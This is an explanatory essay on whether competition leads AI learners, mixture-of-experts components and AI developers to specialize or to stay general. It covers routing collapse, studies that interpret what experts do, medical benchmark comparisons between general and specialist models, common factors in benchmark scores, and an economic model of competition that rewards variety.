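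This theorem also covers $\tau = 1$, where users ignore quality and the platforms don't compete on it. Each learner fits its own loyal audience. So this kind of specialization can arise without competition, as long as different learners keep learning from different kinds of users. Competition on quality can bring this about, as the simulations by Ginart and colleagues show, and so can brand loyalty.

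Narang and colleagues used film ratings, product reviews and census records to measure how much accuracy competing learners lose when they train only on their own users' data. In the census task, five learners used the same simple linear model to predict who has a job in Alabama. One was right only about 60% of the time across the whole population, roughly 18 percentage points below the same kind of model trained on everyone's data. Since the models were of the same kind, missing data caused the gap. But Narang and colleagues had assigned people's favorite platforms by grouping people with similar characteristics, which created the niches in advance. Real platforms' loyal users may resemble one another less.

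The trapped learner could escape by training on its rivals' answers to sample inputs along with its own users' data. In the main version, it sent each input to the platform that people of that type prefer, which required rough information about which platform was likely to be the expert. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to 78%, within about one point of the model trained on everyone's data. In a separate test, 50 sample inputs were enough for most of the gain. Small neural networks became trapped and escaped in the same way.

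### Companies that plan ahead

The learners so far only fit the users they have. A company might instead choose its model to win the largest possible market share. Xu, Wang and Li (2025) analyzed that case in *Heterogeneous Data Game*, where several data sources, such as hospitals with different patients, each choose among competing models. They found that with more than two providers, the outcome depends on how reliably the sources pick the better model. If the sources almost always do, then in any equilibrium where providers don't randomize, the providers offer different models and most specialize in a single source. If the sources choose nearly at random, providers can settle only on offering the same model.

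The two-group example shows why. Suppose three companies all sit at 0, so each has a third of the market. If one moved to 0.8, its loss for group B would fall from 1 to 0.04, and its loss for group A would rise from 1 to 3.24. If group B's users are then about 25 times as likely to choose it as either rival, it wins 92% of that group and almost nobody from group A, which gives it 46% of the whole market. If they are only 3.3 times as likely to choose it, it wins 62% of group B and 3% of group A. This gives it slightly less than the third of the market it already had, so it stays at 0.

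The parameter $\alpha$ has a similar effect in the simulations by Ginart and colleagues. In both models, users who can't tell good service from bad give learners no reason or opportunity to specialize. Planning for market share also limits how far one company can dominate. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), which presents another model of competing classifiers, proves that with two providers, neither can have more than twice the other's share at equilibrium. It also reports that providers give up some accuracy to win users.

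### Does the loop apply to language models?

Dean and colleagues suggest that competition for users could lead language models to specialize. If one model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, users may send each the prompts it already handles well. A group in their analysis can be a type of task, so one person can belong to several. Many people could divide their tasks this way. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), over four in five respondents used at least two AI assistants.

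However, language models learn from much more than their own users' data. Developers train them on huge, heavily overlapping collections of text, which is like giving every predictor a very large starting sample. When users recognize a correct predictor only imperfectly, the minimum harm from competition that Ginart and colleagues could prove shrinks as that sample grows, though their bounds for perfectly informed users don't shrink. Developers also train models on other models' outputs (distillation), which works much like the escape route from the overspecialization trap. Narang and colleagues point to Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

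*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which each writer has a personal language model and gradually adopts some of its style, while the language models retrain on what people write. The language models can stay different permanently if each update gives some extra weight to the model's own writer, but they all converge to the same model if they learn only from the pooled writing. They don't compete for users, so the differences come entirely from the data each one trains on.

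In the most direct evidence on language-model developers, they improved more in categories where they were further behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. A developer that was 10 points further behind the leader in a category improved there by about 4.8 points more in its next release, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. This doesn't fit a loop in which developers learn mainly from users who came for what their models already did well, because they would then improve fastest where they lead. Some strengths and weaknesses did last, since 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Raman and colleagues didn't measure how much any developer retrains on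 its users' data, so the loop could be operating but be weaker than the deliberate effort to catch up.

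## Do the parts of a single network specialize when they compete?

The parts of one neural network can also compete to handle each input and learn from it. If they specialize as a result, a system that looks general from the outside may consist of specialists.

Researchers began building networks with competing parts around 1990 because, when one network learns several subtasks, a change that helps with one often harms another. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues divided the work among several small networks, called experts, and added a gating network that sets how much each expert counts on each case.

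### Judging the blend or judging each expert

Suppose the right answer to a case is $d$, expert $i$ gives the answer $o_i$, and the gate gives that expert a share $p_i$. Earlier designs measured the error of the experts' blended answer:

$$E = \Big\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\Big\|^2$$

Training moves each expert's answer in the direction that lowers the error fastest, which here is

$$2p_i\Big(d - \sum_j p_j o_j\Big)$$

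The part in brackets is the error in the group's combined answer, so it is the same for every expert. Suppose the right answer is 1 and two experts with equal shares answer 1.4 and 0.2. Their combined answer is 0.8, which is too low, so training raises both answers, even though the first was already too high. The error reaches zero when the experts answer 1.6 and 0.4, but neither answer is right, and the system needs both experts for every such case.

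Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on its own answer:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\,\|d - o_i\|^2$$

Expert $i$ now moves in the direction $2p_i(d - o_i)$, which doesn't depend on the other experts' outputs. In the example, the first expert moves down toward 1 and the second moves up. The gate also gives a larger share to any expert whose error is below the weighted average. The errors here are 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.40, so the first expert gains share on cases like this one, and the larger share makes it learn more from them.

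This version works, but early in training, when the shares are equal, the expert with the worst answer moves fastest because it has the farthest to go. Jacobs and colleagues got better results with

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}$$

This error weights each expert's movement by how well it does compared with the others:

$$\frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_j\|^2}}\,(d-o_i)$$

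If two experts with equal shares miss by 2 and by 3, the worse expert moves 1.5 times as fast as the better one under the simpler error. Under this error, the better expert moves about eight times as fast as the worse one, so a small early lead on a case grows quickly.

The networks had to recognize four vowels, spoken by 75 people in words such as "heed" and "hid". They received only two numbers for each vowel, its two lowest resonant frequencies. They were trained on 50 of the speakers and tested on the other 25. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and each expert could draw only one straight boundary, so no expert could separate both pairs well.

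At first, every expert moved toward the same compromise, the best single line for all four vowels. Then small differences grew, and the experts settled on different pairs of vowels. In one run with eight experts, one expert handled the first pair, two shared the slightly curved boundary for the second, and the gate stopped using the other five. In every run with four or eight experts, the gate ended up using only two or three.

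The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size (1,124 with four experts, against 2,209). But every system got 90% of the test cases right, so specialization made learning faster without making the result more accurate. An informal re-run, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, found a similar split between vowels but not the doubling in speed. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1990) found that the information the gate receives strongly influences how the experts divide a task.

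### How a few experts win everything

Many of today's language models use a descendant of this design. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many blocks of parameters side by side, and a router scores them for each token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is

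$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state (the model's internal representation of the token at that point), $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 per layer for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 per layer and also uses 8. The model can therefore store much more than it has to compute with for any one token.

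This formula blends the chosen experts' outputs, so those experts cooperate, much as experts did under the error function that Jacobs and colleagues rejected. The eight experts compete only to be chosen, and an expert that isn't chosen learns nothing from the token's prediction.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers with thousands of experts and found that the router tends to keep choosing the same few. Those experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router chooses them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts with and without terms in the error that penalize an uneven load. Without these terms, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. Each word went to 4 of the 256 experts, so this expert handled about 28% of all words. With the terms, the busiest expert had at most 1.47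 times the average load.

The imbalance also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. All the models in this table used about the same amount of computation per word.

| Experts in the layer | Balancing terms | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (all always in use) | not needed | 45.0 |
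| 32 | yes | 39.7 |
| 256 | no | 39.8 |
| 256 | yes | 35.7 |

Without balancing, 256 experts did no better than 32, because unrestrained competition removed most of the benefit of the extra experts. The image networks of Davtyan and colleagues collapsed similarly when nothing pushed their routers to spread the work.

An expert that receives more tokens gets more training and improves. It should eventually run short of capacity, but by then the other experts may be too far behind to be chosen. The niche-choice game predicted the opposite, because in that game each occupant's payoff falls as a niche gets more crowded.

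Designers therefore add a penalty for crowding. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives a common form of it:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, an even spread gives a penalty of 1, while sending every token to one expert with probability 1 gives a penalty of 4. A newer method adjusts the router's scores instead of the error, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

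Balancing is also meant to keep the hardware evenly busy. The experts often sit on different chips, and one overloaded chip can hold up the rest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an even load can conflict with what the model needs, since useful specialization may be uneven. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the penalty with adjusting scores. With the penalty, the weights the router uses to recognize tokens for different experts became nearly three times more similar.

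Balancing the load over small batches can also prevent experts from specializing by topic. If a small batch of training text is all computer code, the router has to spread code over every expert to keep the load even. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites earlier work in which models balanced this way lost any specialization by topic. Weak balancing over varied text seems to be enough. When Shazeer and colleagues made the balancing terms a hundred times stronger, perplexity did not change.

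### What do the experts specialize in?

Researchers can record a router's choices in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they disagree about what the choices mean, partly because they measure different things.

Some experts clearly get more weight on one language than on another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average weight that routers gave each expert on Hebrew and on English text. The weights differed measurably for 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model, but for only about a quarter of those in a Nemotron model.

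Evidence for specialization by subject is weaker. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In the layers they report in detail, a group of two to five experts, which they call a "standing committee", received between 30% and 70.5% of the router's total weight, averaged over the domains. When they blocked the committee in one layer of one model, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

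They didn't block an equally busy group of other experts for comparison, so some of that drop could come from disrupting any heavily used part of the layer. More seriously, by default they read the router only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end in much the same way whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a related effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. While reading, the model used almost the same experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. Once it began to write its answer, its choices of experts for the two diverged. The standing committee may therefore be partly a result of measuring just before the model answers.

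They argue that because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. Specialization then follows from how the model represents text, and people may not recognize the similarities in those representations. They ran solutions to 30 contest math problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as solutions to different problems by the same model.

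The author's style affected routing as much as the choice of problem did. But every problem was in mathematics, so this comparison can't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. In a separate comparison, hidden states were less similar between passages from a mathematics collection and passages from the general web than between passages from the same collection. This difference would send the mathematics and web passages to different experts.

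If experts don't cover whole subjects, they might do much narrower jobs. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labeled hundreds of experts by having a language model describe the 20 passages in which each expert's output was largest. In a separate run, the model used each label to decide which of 20 new passages involved that expert. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Another continues chemical names, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

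They also wrote sentences to trigger particular experts, such as one where "the elephant in the" should lead to "room". The expert they predicted was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router never chose that expert on sentences meant for other experts.

Herbst and colleagues also find that experts look more specialized when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 groups of words than into 10, which they offer as evidence that the jobs are narrow. This evidence is less convincing, because using smaller groups generally makes any difference between two sets of words look larger.

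Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that each expert does many unrelated jobs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable thing. For every expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert on a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, and random features would fall into about 17 groups. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

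Their explanation is that unrelated topics rarely come up together, so they interfere with each other less inside one expert than related topics would. People divide work in almost the opposite way. A doctor who takes a second job, for example, would do better to choose nursing than plumbing.

Both teams studied OLMoE, so the models alone can't explain the disagreement, but the methods might. The passages where an expert's outputs are largest show its main function and could leave out many smaller ones. The features that predict routing would reflect those smaller functions too.

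*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines individual neurons inside the experts. In six models, the researchers identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

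The neurons for one subject are spread over experts that also serve other subjects, which helps explain why a subject can be hard to see in the router's choices. Which neurons are most active also depends on format. Samples with similar content shared only 35% of their top neurons on average when one was multiple-choice and the other was free writing. These findings are the best evidence that current models specialize internally by subject, but the specialized groups of neurons don't match the division into competing experts.

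### When separate modules do the same work

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London studied the same mismatch in networks small enough to control completely. Each network had two modules of 100 neurons, and each module received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could do its part by recognizing its own digit and signaling to the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

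The experiment varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. On two of three measures, specialization began to rise only when $p$ was below 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. With more connections, each module also processed the other's digit. Network scientists often measure separation by a score that for this design is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

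Its maximum is 0.5. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.41, which looks highly modular, but the modules did largely overlapping work.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) then varied the task and the size of the modules. If the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules didn't specialize, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. When both modules received both pictures, module size mattered most, and the modules specialized once each was too small to recognize both digits. This is direct evidence that a capacity limit can produce specialists, but only when the learner reaches that limit.

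The modules specialized less when they competed than when they fed a shared output. In the competitive version, each module gave its own answer, and the network used the more confident one. Only the module that gave that answer learned directly from the result. Often one module ended up making most of the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that one module deciding while the other supplies information could also count as a division of labor, which their measures don't detect. The networks were tiny and the task had two parts, so the 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to language models.

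### Do generalist models succeed through internal specialization?

A common explanation for the success of mixture-of-experts models is that their experts handle different inputs or different kinds of computation, so each input needs only a few of them. Lasy and colleagues call this the "Specialisation Hypothesis", and Goldfeder and colleagues also use routing to argue for specialization.

Part of the hypothesis has to be true, because the experts in a layer must differ somehow for the extra parameters to be useful. If all 256 were identical, it wouldn't matter which ones the router chose, and the layer would do no better than a single expert. But they don't have to divide the work along lines that people would recognize, and the measurements suggest that they mostly don't.

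It is harder to say how much of the models' success comes from specialization. Shazeer and colleagues lowered perplexity from 45.0 to 34.1 by going from 4 experts to 4,096 with nearly the same computation per word. But the larger model also had about 500 times as many parameters in its hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialization from the effect of greater storage. A better test would compare two models with equal storage and computation, one of which can't specialize. Davtyan and colleagues came close to this with image networks, and specializing gave only a small gain.

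Dense language models also handle a wide range of tasks, even though they have no router or competing experts. Herbst and colleagues compared dense models with routed ones by testing how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. OLMoE, a routed model, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. However, their method searched every expert for the best result, which gave OLMoE more chances to score well. If the difference is real, routing makes internal specialization sharper.

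The experts are also a poor analogy for a population of specialists such as doctors and plumbers, who can do their jobs without each other. Each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts is a small part of one layer and can't produce a word without the rest of the network. For example, an expert that closes brackets can't write the formula inside them.

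## Has competition between AI developers produced specialists or generalists?

The AI industry resembles the contests in the earlier experiments on a far larger scale. At least a dozen developers compete for many of the same customers, and each has limited money, computing power and staff. Yet as of late 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all general-purpose, and each company offers its main models for medicine, law and programming. If competition and limited resources were enough to produce a division of labor, a different company might by now sell the best model for each of these fields.

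Specialist systems exist alongside general ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the abilities of AI models, gives two examples from programming in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*: Cursor's Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and OpenAI's Codex series. But it concludes that models that at least try to do everything dominate the field.

### General models against specialists

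The most direct comparisons of general and specialized models are in medicine, and two large ones had conflicting results. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. It later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and the scores here are from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

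The result was controversial. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version agreed that general models might well score highly on such tests, but thought that flaws in the design undermined the conclusions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, scored +24.7. Among the general models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and source quality.

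OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

Vishwanath and colleagues took their physicians' questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that had received the questions gave the better answers. Physicians may already send each tool the questions it handles best, which would be a small division of labor. But this can't explain all of OpenEvidence's lead, because it also scored 14.1 points higher on accuracy on questions from HealthBench, a public test.

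Neither study isolates the effect of specializing, because the systems also differ in size, age and design. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives the same warning about its own results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, more than any medical model. MedGemma 27B, a much smaller medical model from Google, scored 5.9%, close to the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%.

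A better test compares a specialist with the general model it came from. Google made MedGemma by training its general model, Gemma 3, further on medical material. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests. On medical images it beat much larger general models, and a small version cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive rival.

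Other tests found less benefit from medical training. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% on photographs of wounds and Claude 62.1%, and neither version of MedGemma beat Gemma 3. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested medical models and the general models they were built from on questions about biomedical articles, and found a significant difference for only one pair. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often led on the type of image they had trained on but performed poorly on rare types.

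A company can also specialize a product without changing the model, by building software around it that asks follow-up questions or looks things up. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical systems built this way were modestly more accurate than the plain models but used more than ten times as much text.

In mathematics, a general model overtook specialists within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two systems that Google DeepMind had designed for mathematics together earned 28 of 42 points and needed up to three days for some problems. In 2025, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, earned 35 points within the contest's time limit. The comparison is approximate because the problems were different and Google had given this version extra training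 in mathematics.

OpenAI's Codex models also blur the line between specialists and generalists, since they are general models with further training on code. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a more distinct specialist, built to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids rather than adapted from a chatbot. But a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, so a product that seems to do everything may rely on a specialist for part of the work.

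### What benchmark scores have in common

Test scores are also evidence against specialization, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. If developers had divided the work, a high score in mathematics would be little help in predicting a model's score in programming, or would even predict a low one. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the median correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

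Statisticians summarize such patterns by looking for a common factor, a weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first factor explains a share of

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With four tests, one factor explains 25% of the variation in scores if the scores are unrelated and 92.5% if every correlation is 0.9. For people, one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in cognitive tests, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The figure for AI models is usually higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest sample in this table.

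| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

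Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. These models outperformed others by a wider margin on difficult mathematics than on tests of knowledge. The decline may be real, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Psychologists call this pattern of correlations "general intelligence," which is different from breadth of skill. Models that were all bad at everything, but to different degrees, would show it too. The pattern also depends on the sample. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study of language models found three factors and another found only one.

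The larger difficulty is that models improve over time. Suppose two developers each release a model in 2023 and another in 2025. Developer A's models score 20 and then 80 in mathematics, and 30 and then 70 in programming. Developer B's score 30 and then 70 in mathematics, and 20 and then 80 in programming. In each year, one developer leads in mathematics and the other in programming. Yet the correlation between the two subjects across all four models is 0.92, and the first factor explains 96% of the variation, because both developers improved so much in both subjects. A strong common factor can therefore hide specialization among models released at the same time. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about tests whose results span many years.

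The variation that remains after removing the common factor is more informative about specialization. In Epoch AI's data, the second factor gave positive weight to tests of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness". The factor was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's apparent priorities, which suggests that the company's emphasis was deliberate.

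The difference has persisted in programming but may be fading in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's overall score with its score in a single subject, on the same scale. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than overall. Most scored lower in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their overall scores. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about a year apart, differ by 20 points on this scale. This suggests that Claude is a generalist with a particular strength in software engineering.

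All of these analyses leave out the most specialized systems. Epoch AI included only models with at least eight benchmark scores, and a system like AlphaFold can't take a programming test. The common factors therefore describe how general models differ and can't show how many specialists there are.

### Similar mistakes and similar metaphors

Models with the same overall score could still know different things. To check, Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance when there are three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

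Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that also accounted for the probability models gave to each answer, likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

This is evidence of convergence, but the models could still have different strengths. The measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, while a model that is good at law and one that is good at medicine would differ on questions that only one of them got right. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both choose the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this would happen more often with accurate models.

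Similarity between models can lead many employers to reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently.

Models also resemble one another on open-ended questions, which leave more room for variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They measured how similar two answers were by converting each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71–82%, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models kept comparing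 it to a river.

How surprising this is depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests are only 10–20% similar, but two descriptions of a phone case will be much alike however original their writers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

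Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the rest included comparisons to a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were.

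### The case that competition rewards variety

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) makes an economic argument in the opposite direction. If everyone's AI tool suggests the same slogan, the slogan loses its value, so competition should push people to look for something different. The competitors in this model are people who use AI tools, such as writers and designers, and developers are involved only indirectly.

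Each user has a tool that ranks the possible outputs from most to least likely. Users can adjust how varied the outputs are, but can't change their order. If $C$ users produce the same output, worth $d$ to a user who produces it alone, each gets

$$\frac{d}{C^{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much duplication hurts. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no competition, and at $\gamma = 1$ the users split the value equally.

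Suppose two copywriters use the same tool. Slogan A is worth 3, slogan B is worth 2, and the tool ranks A first. A copywriter with no rival would always choose A. If both choose A, they split its value and get 1.5 each, so either would do better by switching to B alone. If both choose A with the same probability, the equilibrium is 80%, where either slogan earns a copywriter 1.8 on average. But their combined average would rise from 3.6 to 3.8 if they chose A only 60% of the time. Each copywriter ignores the loss that picking the popular slogan causes the other, so competition produces some variety, but less than would maximize their total.

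Raghavan proves that the same pattern holds for any number of outputs and users. When all users have the same tool and play the same strategy, adding users or raising $\gamma$ makes the outputs more varied, meaning that for any $k$, the combined share of the $k$ most popular outputs never grows. The equilibrium is never more varied than the arrangement with the highest total value, but it always achieves at least half that value.

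Because the copywriters' tool always ranks A first, neither can choose B more than half the time. If one of them switches to a second tool that ranks B first, that copywriter can always choose B while the other chooses A, and together they get 5. The second tool is worse by itself, since the slogan it ranks first is worth only 2, but it wins half the market. Raghavan proves that as competition grows, a tool that is better in isolation can end up with fewer users than a worse one. Only a tool that ranks every output in the right order can keep the whole market against any rival.

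Raghavan tested these predictions with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, but in the main experiments players with the same answer split the point. Six small open models played 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh model judged the answers. The players chose a temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely words.

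With one player, Llama 3.1 did better than Phi-3.5, giving a valid answer 92% of the time compared with 68%. With many players, Phi did better. Raising Llama's temperature mostly produced a greater variety of wrong answers, while Phi gave many different right ones. When players could choose between the two, a single player picked Llama, but in larger groups of up to 15, a clear majority picked Phi. For every pair of the six models tested, both kept some users once there were enough players.

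In a second experiment, users chose among four image generators to design app icons, and the icon closest to a customer's target image won. Users didn't all choose the generator that was best on average, and larger groups spread their choices over more generators.

Raghavan concludes that sameness is unlikely to last in competitive markets and that competition among users may lead developers to make their models more different. This is plausible where duplication destroys value, as in advertising or fiction, but many people use AI for work where it doesn't. A programmer who fixes a bug loses nothing if another programmer fixes a similar bug the same way, and a correct diagnosis is just as useful if another doctor has also reached it. In such markets $\gamma$ is close to 0, and developers in Raghavan's model have no reason to make their AI models differ.

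The two copywriters use identical odds at equilibrium, so, as in the Blotto game, their variety isn't specialization. Phi won at Scattergories because it could give more valid answers than Llama, which made it broader in the respect that mattered. Competition between users can therefore reward a tool for filling a gap that other tools leave or for having the widest range.

### Why developers build generalists

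Unlike a losing learner in the NichePopulation contest, a developer that falls behind can still learn. It can train on similar data, hire the leader's staff, copy its published methods or train on its model's outputs. This difference probably matters a great deal, and it is consistent with the catching up that Raman and colleagues found.

Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and training on other models' outputs as possible reasons the models are alike, although the companies keep the details private. Neither explains why the models are broad, since developers could also copy one another's narrow models.

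AI models could be broad because of transfer, where training on one task improves performance on others, or because developers pay to improve many separate abilities that customers want. Epoch AI uses "deep" for the case where one underlying ability drives all the scores, and "contingent" for the case where the abilities are separate. Either would produce a strong common factor in the scores. Language models overtook specialized systems at many language tasks when they were first trained on large amounts of web text, which looks like transfer. But Claude's weakness in mathematics, and the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries, point to separate abilities.

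One way to tell the two apart is to test models on an unusual task that no developer trained for. In a deep world, the models with high overall scores should still do best. Such a test is hard to design because outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

In either world, a general model has an economic advantage. Its developer pays for most of the training once and can then sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers, while the developer of a specialist model has to recover its costs from one market. Customers also don't have to choose a different product for each task, though many still use more than one assistant. And developers can raise more money and buy more chips, whereas learners in the divided-capacity game specialized because each had a fixed unit of effort.

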